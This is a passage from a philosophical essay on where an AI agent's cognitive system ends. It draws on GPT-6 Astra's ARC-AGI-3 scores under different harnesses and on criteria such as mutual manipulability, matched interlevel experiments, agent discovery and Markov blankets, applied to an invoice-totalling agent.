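The two options are also less distinct than they sound. To play a game that lasts hundreds of turns, even a bare model needs software to show it each new position and control what it sees of the earlier ones. A score on such a game therefore always measures a model plus some scaffold, however simple.

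### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the non-profit ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. Players get no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how far a player gets and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports headline scores of 62.7% with what it calls the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

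The harnesses differ in what reaches the model from earlier turns. Before it replies, Astra produces private reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every provider, that lets the model carry forward any visible notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter also preserves the private reasoning between requests and uses compaction in long conversations, replacing earlier material with a summary so that the conversation fits in the context window.

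Astra's headline scores also come from different reasoning effort settings, 62.7% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so two things differ between them. ARC Prize's full results allow a cleaner comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
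| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing only the harness raises the score by 35.9 points at maximum effort and by 80.5 points at low effort. Small differences within a column may mean nothing, because ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run. The gap between the columns is far too large to be explained by variation between runs.

The gap also fits an earlier experiment by the model's developer. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why the older GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. ARC Prize's official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh and spent a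 long time on each action. Retaining the reasoning and switching on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its finding. Neither comparison separates the effect of retained reasoning from that of compaction, which would require a removal test on each.

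ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Because both models used the same harness, it is a background factor in this comparison, and the models explain the difference in scores. ARC Prize uses the Provider Adapter to ask a different question, which is how well a model performs with the context-management features its provider designed for it. The 99.9% therefore belongs to Astra together with those features.

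Many people compared Astra's 99.9%, which OpenAI had announced as the model's score on the benchmark, with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage did too. The two figures come from different models and different harnesses, so nobody can credit the whole difference to the new model. The jump from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large.

Pöyhönen's criterion, taken literally, gives an odd result if we consider only the contrast between 98.6% and 62.7% for Astra at maximum effort. The weights are the same on both sides, so they count as background, and the cognitive system behind the difference consists only of context management. Nobody would describe the player of the game that way. Pöyhönen avoids this result because his criterion applies to a whole set of explananda. If the set also includes the difference between Astra and Sol, the weights become part of the system again. But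 somebody has to include that second contrast, and a report on a single experiment may not contain it.

In the table, Astra's score with the Standard harness rises steadily from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, although it did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, effort makes almost no difference, perhaps partly because scores near 100% have little room to rise. Even so, "Astra plays better when it reasons more" is a sensitive generalisation, rather like the forgetting curve. Someone who had seen only the Standard results would badly misjudge how much Astra depends on reasoning effort with the Provider Adapter.

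OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which test conditions are right. OpenAI says it trains its models with their private reasoning retained, and its own products retain it too. On this view, the Standard harness hid an ability that Sol already had. The adapter's design supports this reading, since it adds no facts about the games and only preserves what the model has already worked out or seen. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed with the Standard harness, where the model has to decide for itself what to write down. The disagreement is over whether deciding what to keep is part of the ability being tested. If it is, the adapter does some of the work for the model, but if it isn't, the Standard harness adds a difficulty that has little to do with playing the game.

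Comparing Astra with people doesn't settle where the boundary falls. ARC Prize reports that Astra, at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The adapter makes Astra's situation more like a person's, since people also remember their plans from one move to the next. But people play without a scratch pad, whereas Astra can keep written notes in either harness.

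ARC Prize also ran Astra in a more elaborate harness called PRO-LONG, where the model could execute code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for finding a route, fighting and predicting patrols. ARC Prize describes the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter. By the contrastive test, the Provider Adapter scores also reflect combined performance, because context management accounts for more than 35 points.

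### Too many systems

If the boundary can change with every question, there may be as many cognitive systems as questions. Rupert raised this worry about extended cognition in general, and Pöyhönen accepts that it applies to his account. He calls his position cognitive systems pluralism and denies that it is a defect, because he sees no reason to expect cognitive science to be tidier than biology. Biologists already classify the same things in several ways. *Eye*, for example, is a legitimate category for some purposes, but eyes vary too much to form a single kind for more detailed work.

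He also denies that the number of systems is unlimited. Scientists inherit the phenomena they try to explain from earlier research and share them with colleagues who use the same methods and vocabulary. He argues that the set of phenomena to explain is fixed within a given scientific field, so the criterion gives unambiguous results there.

His own example makes this hard to accept. Laboratory and everyday memory researchers both study memory, yet he presents them as trying to explain partly different things and drawing different boundaries. He could reply that they are two fields. But if we distinguish fields by the questions people ask, saying that a field fixes the questions adds very little. The reply works best for a community that agreed on its questions for other reasons, such as a long shared history.

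Researchers studying AI agents don't seem to form such a community yet. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that studies of machine cognition differ in whether they are about the model, the system or the environment. Trott thinks it is too early for strong theoretical claims about how the components fit together. Evaluators also disagree. OpenAI recommends comparing models with retained reasoning and compaction switched on, while ARC Prize keeps its provider-neutral harness for comparisons and now reports both results. ARC Prize's policy is to label every score with the harness used, because it considers the two harnesses to answer different questions. These labels show readers which question a score answers, but they don't settle which questions researchers should ask.

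Rupert also argues, in work from 2010 that Pöyhönen discusses, that developmental psychologists have little use for explaining how a person together with some particular artefact develops. They want to explain what the person can do. Pöyhönen replies that the person's own abilities may depend on such surroundings. For example, adults differ in how they remember their own lives, and one explanation traces this to how their caregivers talked with them about past events. Researchers who looked only inside the adult's head would miss this influence. The example shows that outside factors belong in the explanation of development. It shows less clearly that the caregiver is part of the adult's memory system today, since she may have shaped that system decades ago and taken no part in it since. Rupert himself proposes deciding what belongs to a cognitive system by which components persist across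 many tasks.

### Whether explanatory power can choose

A more radical objection is that explanatory power can never decide between the rival views of the boundary. Hvorecký and Miłkowski set out the argument in *Theoretical virtues of cognitive extension* before answering it. When somebody uses a tool to solve a problem, the tool is part of the environment on the situated (or embedded) view, part of the person's mind on the extended view, and part of a larger system that contains them both on the distributed view. On this argument, all three views describe the same causes and therefore explain the phenomenon equally well, so they differ only in their labels.

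Hvorecký and Miłkowski answer that the views don't explain the same phenomenon, because theorists define what they are explaining from their own perspective. They discuss the audience effect, in which people express emotions more strongly in front of others. Bowlers, for instance, smile more when they turn towards their friends than when the ball hits the pins. A situated theorist sees an individual responding to a setting, an extended theorist treats the onlookers as part of the emotion, and a distributed theorist holds that everyone present shares it.

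This answer is not very convincing once we state what needs explaining as a contrast. "Why do bowlers smile more at their friends than at the pins?" is the same question for all three theorists, and all three will mention the friends. The same is true of Astra, as it was of Otto's notebook. Two engineers who draw the boundary in different places will both expect the score to fall if somebody switches context management off.

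Hvorecký and Miłkowski have a better point about generality and simplicity. Cognitive scientists prefer to build theories on structures that stay the same across tasks. Herbert Simon counted a person's memory as part of an inner environment, not as part of the system, because learning keeps changing it. An extended system that includes a notebook for one task and a calculator for the next lacks that stability, so the extended view may be less general and less simple than its rivals. By this reasoning, researchers who want general results should study the weights, which stay the same while the tools and files vary. But Astra's results with different amounts of reasoning suggest a limit to that approach, because what happened at each level of effort depended heavily on the harness, even though the weights were the same throughout.

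Pöyhönen can concede most of the argument from equivalence. He says explicitly that explanatory power can't show extended cognition to be true, but on his account it can help us decide which variables to include in an explanation. An evaluator who reports Astra's score without naming the harness has left out a variable worth at least 35 points, whether or not she thinks the harness is part of the mind.

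## Tests that intervene on both the component and the whole system

Pöyhönen's differential influence criterion lets the boundary change with the question. Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, wants an objective boundary that experiments can find. He takes his test from biology, where researchers already have ways of identifying which parts belong to a mechanism. Since the test needs no theory of what makes a process cognitive, he thinks it could make the dispute over extended cognition empirical.

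The researchers intervene in two directions. They change a part and watch the whole, and they change what the whole is doing and watch the part. The philosopher Carl Craver turned this practice into a criterion, mutual manipulability, in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. Let $\varphi$ stand for what the candidate component is doing and $\psi$ for the phenomenon to be explained. The criterion has two conditions:

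- **M1:** when an ideal intervention sets $\varphi$ to $\varphi_1$, $\psi$ takes the value $f(\varphi_1)$.
- **M2:** when an ideal intervention sets $\psi$ to $\psi_1$, $\varphi$ takes the value $f(\psi_1)$.

Here $f$ means only that one value depends on the other, and the dependence may be probabilistic. An intervention is ideal if it changes its target and affects the other variable only through that target. M1 experiments are called bottom-up, and M2 experiments are called top-down.

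Kaplan's example comes from research on touch. In the 1960s, Vernon Mountcastle and his colleagues did the top-down experiment. They applied a vibrating stimulus to monkeys' skin and found neurons in the cortex that fired in time with it. Ranulfo Romo's group did the bottom-up experiment in 1998. They trained monkeys to report which of two vibrations was faster, then replaced one vibration with electrical stimulation of the same neurons. The monkeys did the task just as well, which is strong evidence that these neurons are part of the mechanism for telling vibrations apart.

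### Changing the tool, then changing the task

Suppose an experimenter has the invoice agent and a complete log of its calls. For the bottom-up half, she makes the calculator add 10% to every sum, as in the contrastive test, and the total changes. For the top-down half, she leaves the calculator alone and changes the task. The log shows a call to the calculator when she asks for the total but not when she asks only for the supplier's name, so the calculator passes both halves.

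| Component | Change the component | Change the task | Passes both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | The total changes | The model requests it for totals, not for names | Yes |
| Notes file | The currency changes | The same text enters every input | No |
| Web search tool | No effect when totalling these invoices | The model may request it for an unknown supplier | Only for tasks that use it |
| The log itself | No effect | The entries change | No |
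| Power supply | Cutting it stops the answer | Longer tasks draw more power | Yes |

Testing in only one direction isn't enough. The log, for example, changes with every task, but editing it changes no answer. Kaplan makes the same point about blood flow in the brain. It rises reliably during mental work, which makes brain scanning possible, but he doesn't count the rise as part of the work.

The notes file has the opposite problem, because its contents affect the answer but the task doesn't affect its contents, and the control loop inserts the file whatever the task is. Kaplan discusses a similar case in geckos, which climb using weak molecular forces between the hairs on their feet and the wall. Changing the wall's surface changes how strongly the gecko grips, but gripping doesn't change the wall, so he treats the wall as a background condition. Tuna swim about seven times faster than estimated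 from their muscle power, partly because they create and exploit small vortices in the water. Since the vortices and the swimming affect each other, Kaplan accepts the vortices as parts of an extended swimming mechanism, though he excludes large ocean currents.

He provisionally groups Otto's notebook with the vortices, because Otto would rewrite entries as he used it. By that reasoning, a notes file that the agent updates during a task would pass, while the invoice agent's file, which it only reads, would not. But a small change to the control loop could reverse that result. If the loop fetched the file only when the model requested it, the log would show the file in use for some tasks and not others. The file's use would then respond to the task, even though the answer would depend on the line about euros exactly as before.

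The result depends heavily on which variable describes the component. The model fails the top-down half of the test if we describe it by its weights, which stay the same whatever the task, but passes easily if we describe it by the computation it performs. Craver's formulation is about activities, which favours the computation, but then we have to decide what counts as the activity of a file.

Kaplan also says that his criterion is only sufficient, so failing it doesn't prove that something isn't a component. But he excludes the gecko's wall because it fails the criterion, which is inconsistent. If the criterion is only sufficient, it can't exclude anything, so it can't draw a boundary.

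### The heart passes both ways

The table's result for the power supply is unwelcome, and Pöyhönen gives an equivalent example for animals. Stopping a person's heart stops them from remembering a route. Intervening on the whole organism, by suffocating the person, drastically affects the heart. Mutual manipulability therefore seems to make the heart part of the system for spatial memory.

Kaplan answers with a stricter bottom-up experiment, in which inhibiting the component and stimulating it must both change the performance. Stopping the heart prevents someone from recognising objects, but making it work harder doesn't correspondingly alter recognition, so the heart fails the test. The power supply would presumably fail too, since extra power doesn't improve the agent's arithmetic.

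Pöyhönen finds the extra demand slightly ad hoc, since Kaplan introduces it only to deal with cases like this one. He also thinks it is too strict, because a genuine component may be necessary at its normal level and make no further difference above it. The calculator is an example, because running it faster or more often would not change a total it already gets right. If stimulating a component means pushing it beyond its normal level, Kaplan's demand excludes the calculator as well as the heart.

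We could instead define stimulation as activating a component that would otherwise be idle. The calculator would then pass, but the top-down half of the test would still count suffocation as a valid change to the whole system. Pöyhönen argues that to rule this out, we have to say in advance which changes to the whole count as cognitive. Changing the agent's task would count, but unplugging the agent would not. He concludes that Kaplan relies on an unacknowledged prior choice of what to explain.

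### Nobody can intervene on the whole alone

A more technical objection concerns the top-down half. M2 requires an ideal intervention on the phenomenon, here the agent's totalling of the invoices. But the totalling consists of the model's calls, the loop's steps and the calculator's sum, so nobody can change it without changing at least one of them.

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter published this argument in 2016, and Baumgartner and Casini (2025) restate it in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. Craver holds that a whole does not cause changes in its own parts, because the relation between them is constitution rather than causation. If so, and if the whole is not identical to its parts, then anything that changes the whole must change the parts by a separate causal route. An ideal intervention can't have such a route. Every intervention on a whole is therefore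 "fat-handed", the philosophical term for an intervention that affects several things at once, and the ideal intervention that M2 requires is impossible.

An experimenter who changes the agent's task by typing is changing an input and following the consequences. She never acts on the totalling directly. In the log, the new wording enters the first input and alters the model's output, which determines whether the loop runs the calculator.

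### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, repair the criterion along these lines. They now treat the phenomenon as a process that begins with an input, $\psi_{in}$, and ends with an output, $\psi_{out}$, instead of as a whole object doing something. For example, when someone touches the roundworm *C. elegans* on the head, it backs away. The touch is the input, the backward movement is the output, and the components are the neurons and muscles that carry the process from one to the other. A top-down experiment now only has to provide the input, which raises no special difficulty.

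One attraction of this picture is that it doesn't need an object with a clear edge. A riverbank erodes by a mechanism even though no single object does the eroding. Similarly, an agent's model, files and tools could be parts of one mechanism even if they run on different companies' computers.

The new criterion is called matched interlevel experiments. For the invoice agent, let the input be the arrival of the three invoices and the output be a total of 4,200 in the answer. The experimenter has to establish four things about the calculator:

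- **Blocking:** when the invoices arrive but she prevents the calculator from returning a sum, the answer changes or never comes.
- **Triggering:** when she sets the calculator going herself, the total appears in the answer.
- **Ordinary running:** when the invoices arrive and the answer gives the total, the log also shows the calculator at work.
- **Matching:** what the calculator does in the blocking and triggering experiments is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, as what it does in ordinary runs.

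For the triggering experiment, she could empty the document store, send the three amounts to the calculator herself and let the loop put the result into the model's next input. The matching condition guards against abnormal effects. A calculator that returned a million digits might fill the context window and ruin the answer, but we would learn little from that about what the calculator contributes when it returns 4,200.

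A full log makes these tests much easier to run on an AI system than on worms. The experimenter can replay a run up to the point where the calculator returns its figure, change only that figure, and let the run continue. If the model always picks the most probable token, any difference in the answer comes from that change.

Craver and colleagues offer these conditions as sufficient but not necessary. People have two kidneys, either of which can regulate the concentration of the blood, so removing one may have no effect even though both are components. An agent has the same kind of redundancy if its model adds up the invoices unaided whenever the calculator fails. Another exception is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds in place the spindle that turns with the pedals. Craver and colleagues count it as part of the mechanism even though stimulating it cannot make the bicycle move.

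The experiments rest on the claim that a component must lie causally between the input and the output. Aizawa asks whether the criterion is meant to describe what scientists actually do or only to list jointly sufficient conditions. Such a list would be enough for an engineer who wants a procedure, provided the conditions really are sufficient.

### What "between" could mean

Baumgartner and Casini argue that the repair fails, first because it gives up the distinction between constitution and causation. Tapping the worm changes the input to its behaviour, but it doesn't change the relation between taps and movements, which is what the phenomenon now consists of. To change that relation, someone would have to rewire the worm's nervous system. Likewise, giving the agent a new batch of invoices doesn't change how it turns invoices into totals. The experiments therefore trace ordinary causal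 steps between events. In *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, Şerban (2026) similarly concludes that the new account reduces constitution to causal mediation.

This matters a great deal to philosophers who wanted constitutive explanation to be a distinct kind of explanation, but less for deciding what to include in an agent. If the calculator carries information from the invoices to the answer, an engineer probably doesn't need to know whether it also constitutes the totalling in some non-causal sense.

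The complaint about demarcation is more damaging here. Because the conditions are only sufficient, a component that fails them might still belong to the system. Several advocates of extended cognition have adopted the criterion as a neutral test. One has used it to argue that a wearable holographic device and its holograms are parts of a person's process of predicting protein structure. Baumgartner and Casini reply that the test can't be neutral, since it can include things outside the body but never exclude them. Likewise, it can't exclude the web search tool from the invoice agent, however many experiments show no effect.

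They also find three things that "causally between" might mean, and difficulties with each.

It might mean lying on a causal path from input to output. In that case, two experiments are enough to establish the path, and the matching condition is unnecessary. An ordinary run shows that the invoices activate the calculator, and either blocking or triggering the calculator shows that it affects the answer.

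It might instead mean taking part in a continuous process in which the input changes the component and that change affects the output. Baumgartner and Casini construct a case that passes all four conditions without any such process. Their case is abstract, but it can be restated as three versions of the control loop. In each version, the model writes out its own sum whenever invoices arrive.

| Version | When the calculator runs | When the agent delivers a total |
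|---|---|---|
| A | In every run, with or without invoices | If the calculator has run and the model has written a sum |
| B | Only if an experimenter sets it going | If the calculator has run |
| C | When invoices arrive | If the model has written a sum |

Suppose the experimenter does the blocking experiment on version A. The invoices arrive, she stops the calculator and no total appears. She does the triggering experiment on version B, and a total appears. She then observes an ordinary run of version C and finds a total and a calculator call in the log. The calculator did the same kind of thing each time, so she has met every condition. But there is no version in which the invoices affect the calculator and the calculator in turn affects whether a total is delivered. In A the calculator runs regardless of the invoices, in B the invoices don't start it, and in C its result is ignored.

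Software changes often, so someone who combines experiments from different weeks may be combining different versions of the agent. Baumgartner and Casini recommend an established alternative, which is to keep the background conditions stable, block the other route and see whether changing the input still changes the output. For the agent, this means using one version of the loop and holding the model's own sum as it would have been without the change. The experimenter then adds or removes the invoices and checks whether this affects the delivery of a total. If she has a log, she can hold the sum steady by pasting in what the model wrote in an earlier run. Under this reading of "between", and in ideal conditions, this test can exclude components as well as include them.

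The bicycle bracket suggests a third reading, because pedalling doesn't change the bracket. It is a standing condition that affects how well pedalling moves the bicycle. If such conditions count as components, being a component can't require lying causally between the input and the output. It would also be hard to exclude gravity, oxygen and a moderate temperature. Craver and colleagues could admit only standing conditions that are parts of the bicycle, but they have given up defining the phenomenon by an object with parts.

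In a language model, this problem affects much more than parts like brackets. The model's computation responds to the invoices as the spindle responds to the pedals, but the weights and the line about euros stay the same. If we exclude standing conditions from the mechanism, we exclude the weights while keeping the computation that uses them, but if we include standing conditions, we also include the power supply. We could include only the standing conditions that are parts of the agent, but that requires already knowing which things are parts of the agent, which is what we wanted to find out.

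### Making the impossibility into the test

Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory, called No De-Coupling, that starts from the fat-handed problem instead of trying to avoid it. Nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts, and they propose that constitution is this unbreakable connection. A component belongs to a set of parts that meets four conditions. The parts fall within the space and time that the phenomenon occupies. Every cause of a change in the phenomenon also changes at least one of the parts. Removing any part from the set would break this connection. Finally, the connection holds however many further causes researchers examine.

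To apply this to the agent, an experimenter would propose a set of components, such as the model's computation, the loop's steps and the calculator's sum. She would then change the totalling in as many ways as she could, by rewording the task, editing the invoices or altering the code, and check the log each time to see whether any component in the set had changed. A change in the totalling that left them all unchanged would refute the set. Failing repeatedly to find such a change would make her more confident in the set, but never certain. She would also need to check whether a smaller set passes the same test.

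Unlike matched interlevel experiments, this theory can exclude things. Baumgartner and Casini include both kidneys, perhaps in different sets, and leave out the bracket, on the assumption that it is a standing condition. For our purposes, the theory's weakness is its condition about space and time. They say mechanists generally take for granted which things are parts of which, and they do so themselves. That is reasonable for a kidney, but someone who thinks the agent only uses the calculator will deny that the calculator's operation falls within the agent's thinking, and the theory offers no experiment to settle the disagreement.

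### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, an AI safety paper, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to identify agents from experiments instead of assuming in advance which parts of a system make decisions. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a profit-maximising firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

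Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, and because of some ice it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. When an experimenter changes the cheese's probability of being on the right to 0.1, the figures swap. A mouse that has learned of the change will go left.

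The procedure turns this idea into a search. For every ordinary variable, such as the mouse's choice, its position or whether it gets the cheese, the experimenter adds a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on others. The mouse's decision rule is one of these, and so is the probability of slipping. She then works as follows:

1. She holds every variable fixed except two, $W$ and $V$, changes $W$ and watches $V$. If the change in $W$ alters how probable any value of $V$ is, for at least one setting of the other variables, she draws an arrow from $W$ to $V$.
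2. For each arrow between mechanism variables, she checks two things. Does the response persist when the first ordinary variable no longer affects anything further? Does it vanish when the second no longer affects anything?
3. If both answers are yes, she marks the arrow as *terminal*. The variable whose mechanism responds is a decision, and the one it responds to is a utility, something the agent values for its own sake.
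4. She groups the decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect, and treats each group as one agent.

The cheese is a utility because the mouse's rule still responds when the cheese's usual location changes, even though getting the cheese leads to nothing further. The mouse cares about slipping only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If that link is cut, the mouse stops adapting to the ice.

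To try this on the invoice agent, an experimenter could make the calculator add 10% to its results in every run for a month and give the agent feedback on its totals. One faulty run would not be enough, because the agent needs a chance to discover the change. She would then check the log to see whether the model had stopped requesting the calculator or started correcting the calculator's figures.

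The calculator itself would not adapt. It would keep adding 10% however badly the totals came out, and a loop with fixed code would keep passing the figures along. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat is not an agent for the same reason, because it would carry on as before if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

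They draw a similar line in machine learning. A policy that has finished training is generally not an agent, because its weights no longer change, while the system that includes the training process is. By this standard, the invoice agent's model would not qualify, because its weights are frozen, but the assembled agent might. If it recorded in its notes file that the calculator overstates every sum, later runs could go differently without any change to the weights. In that case, only the combination of the model, the loop and the file would adapt.

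But whether the model really adapts depends on which variables the experimenter lists. If she includes the contents of the notes file as something the model observes before it decides, its rule may have been the same all along: use the calculator unless the notes warn against it. If she leaves the file out, the same log shows a decision rule that changed when the calculator did.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Their procedure can find a decision only if the list of variables includes the utility it serves or a variable through which it affects that utility, and only if the experimenter can make changes the system can respond to. Even then, it may report decisions that don't exist. They prove that the result is fully correct only under stronger assumptions, including that every agent always chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. A language model that occasionally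 overlooks a warning in its notes would violate that assumption.

This test sorts variables into decisions, utilities and everything else, so it also isn't quite a test of which components produce a capacity. The calculator's figure falls into the last group, as does the ice under the mouse's feet. By mutual manipulability, the same calculator is a component. Someone could accept both results, since the first is about what chooses and the second is about what produces the capacity.

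A related paper, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), considers a machine as it is, regardless of how it was created. It examines whether we can consistently interpret the machine's internal states as the beliefs of a decision-maker solving a problem in which it must act without seeing the full state of its surroundings. Even a machine with no outputs can have such an interpretation, with "actions" that exist only within the interpretation. Being frozen therefore doesn't by itself rule a model out. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) uses adaptation for another purpose. One of its algorithms mixes two changes to the environment in different proportions and estimates the proportion at which the best decision switches. The paper uses such switches to recover facts about the environment's causal structure from the policy.

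### Choosing the phenomenon first

Every test for components requires someone to choose a phenomenon first. Mutual manipulability needs a value for $\psi$, matched interlevel experiments need an input and an output, and No De-Coupling needs a whole for the parts to be coupled to. Craver and colleagues accept this explicitly and say that there is no mechanism of the worm, only mechanisms for the things it does.

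Kaplan could reply that the boundary is objective once the phenomenon is settled. But Pöyhönen says the same about his own criterion, and he expects the two approaches to produce similar boundaries in practice. They disagree mostly about whether to call the result one objective boundary or many.

The procedure in *Discovering Agents* comes closest to avoiding the choice, because the experimenter doesn't have to specify the system's goal. She can discover that the mouse is after the cheese, but only if the cheese is among the variables she records. If she records how much each calculator call costs but not whether the totals are right, she may find an agent that saves money and miss the one that adds up invoices.

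## Drawing the line where information flow narrows

The tests so far all require choosing what to explain. Other criteria depend on how much information the parts of a system exchange, and they put the boundary where that flow narrows. If these criteria worked, an engineer could find an agent's boundary from how its parts are connected, without making that choice first.

### Interfaces and gradients

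The philosopher John Haugeland developed the idea in *Mind embodied and embedded*, drawing on Herbert Simon's principles for analysing systems. He defines an interface as a point of contact where the interactions between two parts are well-defined, reliable and relatively simple. A component is a fairly self-contained part that interacts with other components only through interfaces, and a system is a fairly self-contained set of components that interact in this way.

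Haugeland used these definitions to argue that the mind extends into the world. A driver can get from Berkeley to San Jose by taking Interstate 880 south, staying on it and getting off at the end. Haugeland counts the road as part of the system that finds the way. He thinks people's senses generally connect them to the world through dense, constantly varying interactions, so no interface separates people from the world.

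Clark (2007), in *Re-Inventing Ourselves*, illustrates this kind of contact with baseball. A fielder can catch a fly ball without working out where it will land, by running so that its path looks straight against the background. What he sees steers him at every moment. When an agent calls a calculator, by contrast, the model writes a request in an agreed format and gets back a short piece of text. This exchange fits Haugeland's definition of an interface almost perfectly. The blog post *Haugeland on Systems* suggests that his theory may suit some electronic systems well but some biological ones much less.

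Edwin Hutchins, who studied the crews of naval vessels, proposed a relative version in 1995. According to *What Is a Cognitive System?* (Rupert, 2019), he placed the boundary at a "steep gradient" in the density of interaction among media, where interaction means the computational transformation of representations. By this criterion, a crew and many of its instruments can sometimes form a single cognitive system.

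In the invoice agent, information flow drops most steeply at the edge of the model. Each call involves billions of arithmetic operations, while the whole run includes only two requests to tools. Information flow drops again around the whole agent, because the accountant sends one task and receives one answer, while the parts exchange several messages. Hutchins draws his line at the second kind of drop, even though far more presumably happens inside each sailor's brain than between sailors. So we can't choose between the two drops using the gradient alone.

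### Counting bits

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. One token carries at most

$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}$$

so a 500-token reply from a tool carries at most about 8,300 bits, or roughly one kilobyte. Inside the model, each token position has an internal state at every layer, which is a long list of numbers for the next layer to work on. If the list has 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, it has room for

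$$8{,}192 \times 16 = 131{,}072 \text{ bits}$$

One position in one layer can therefore hold nearly 16 times as much information as the entire reply. Across the reply's 500 positions, a single layer can hold about 65.5 million bits.

These figures are capacities, and the amount of information actually transmitted may be far smaller. A token carries 16.6 bits only if all 100,000 possible tokens are equally likely, and real text is much more predictable. If the calculator can return only whole numbers below 10,000, its reply carries at most 13.3 bits, however many tokens it takes up.

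The internal figure is an even rougher guide to information flow. The model computes its internal states from the text in its window, so with fixed weights they can't contain more information about the tool's reply than the reply did. The states have room for 65.5 million bits but hold at most 8,300 bits about the reply, combined with the rest of the model's input and what it learned in training.

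A count of bits also doesn't measure how much the information matters. If euros and dollars are equally likely, the line in the notes file that gives the currency carries only one bit, but changing that bit changes the answer.

The comparison does show that a model's layers can exchange much more information with each other than a model and a tool can exchange through text. An engineer can also read everything the calculator sent, but she would struggle to interpret millions of bits of internal state.

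### The case for stopping at the model

This supports a serious argument for drawing the boundary around the model alone. Only text passes between the model and its tools, so an engineer can study each separately. She can record what the calculator returns for each request and what the model writes for each input, and combine the two records. Once she knows that the calculator returned 4,200, knowing how it works inside doesn't help her explain what the model did next.

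Rupert makes an argument from simplicity, originally about people. Psychologists get consistent results when they study individuals and vary the materials around them, which suggests that there is at least one integrated cognitive system inside the skin. Anyone who believes in an extended system must still describe this internal system, the external materials and the interface between them. Calling the whole collection a second cognitive system adds an entity without explaining anything more. Rupert would accept an extended system only if it were integrated in the same way as the internal one. He measures integration by how reliably mechanisms contribute together. The inference from consistent results to an internal system is less secure for language models, because GPT-6 Astra's results changed so much with its harness.

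Pöyhönen partly accepts the argument. He expects that treating the parts as separate systems will usually "work quite well" if researchers can find low-bandwidth interfaces between them. He makes an exception for parts that affect each other in complicated ways, such as the spouses who remember a hotel together. By this standard, the calculator looks like a separate system, because it receives one request and returns one figure, which the model copies.

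But a narrow channel can still carry a complicated interaction. The couple remember by talking, which is also a narrow channel. A coding agent may work similarly, writing a program, running tests, reading the errors and revising the program fifty times. Each message could be short, yet an engineer would need to follow the whole exchange to explain why the final program handles leap years correctly. So the argument from narrow text interfaces is much stronger for the calculator than for the test suite.

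A narrow interface doesn't show that only one side of it belongs to the system. On Haugeland's definition, systems are made of components that meet at interfaces, so we should expect to find interfaces inside them. Clark points out that computers on a very fast network can work as a single resource, but we still regard them as distinct machines because someone can disconnect each one at a well-defined point and connect another. He concludes that interfaces don't have to be narrow.

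The model-only boundary faces a further difficulty. The invoice agent's three calls to the model are connected only by text, since the first call can affect the second only through the context window. If a text channel were enough to separate two systems, the run would contain three separate cognitive systems. A defender could reply that all three calls use the same weights, but then the shared weights unify the system and the width of the channel no longer matters.

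### Markov blankets

Statistics has a more formal way to say that one thing separates two others. Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket for networks of variables that depend on one another. A variable's blanket is the smallest set of other variables such that, once we know their values, nothing else in the network improves our estimate of that variable.

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets* (2021), set out the simplest case, in which $x_3$ shields $x_1$ and $x_2$ from each other:

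$$p(x_1, x_2 \mid x_3) = p(x_1 \mid x_3)\,p(x_2 \mid x_3)$$

For the invoice agent, let $x_1$ be the currency in the notes file, $x_3$ the currency in the model's window and $x_2$ the currency in the answer. Suppose the file is equally likely to say euros or dollars. The control loop copies the wrong currency into the window in one run out of ten, and the model contradicts its window in one run out of ten. If we know only that the file says euros, the probability of an answer in euros is

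$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

If the file contains "dollars", the probability is 0.18. But once we see "euros" in the window, we estimate the probability at 0.9 whatever the file contains, even though the file helped cause the answer.

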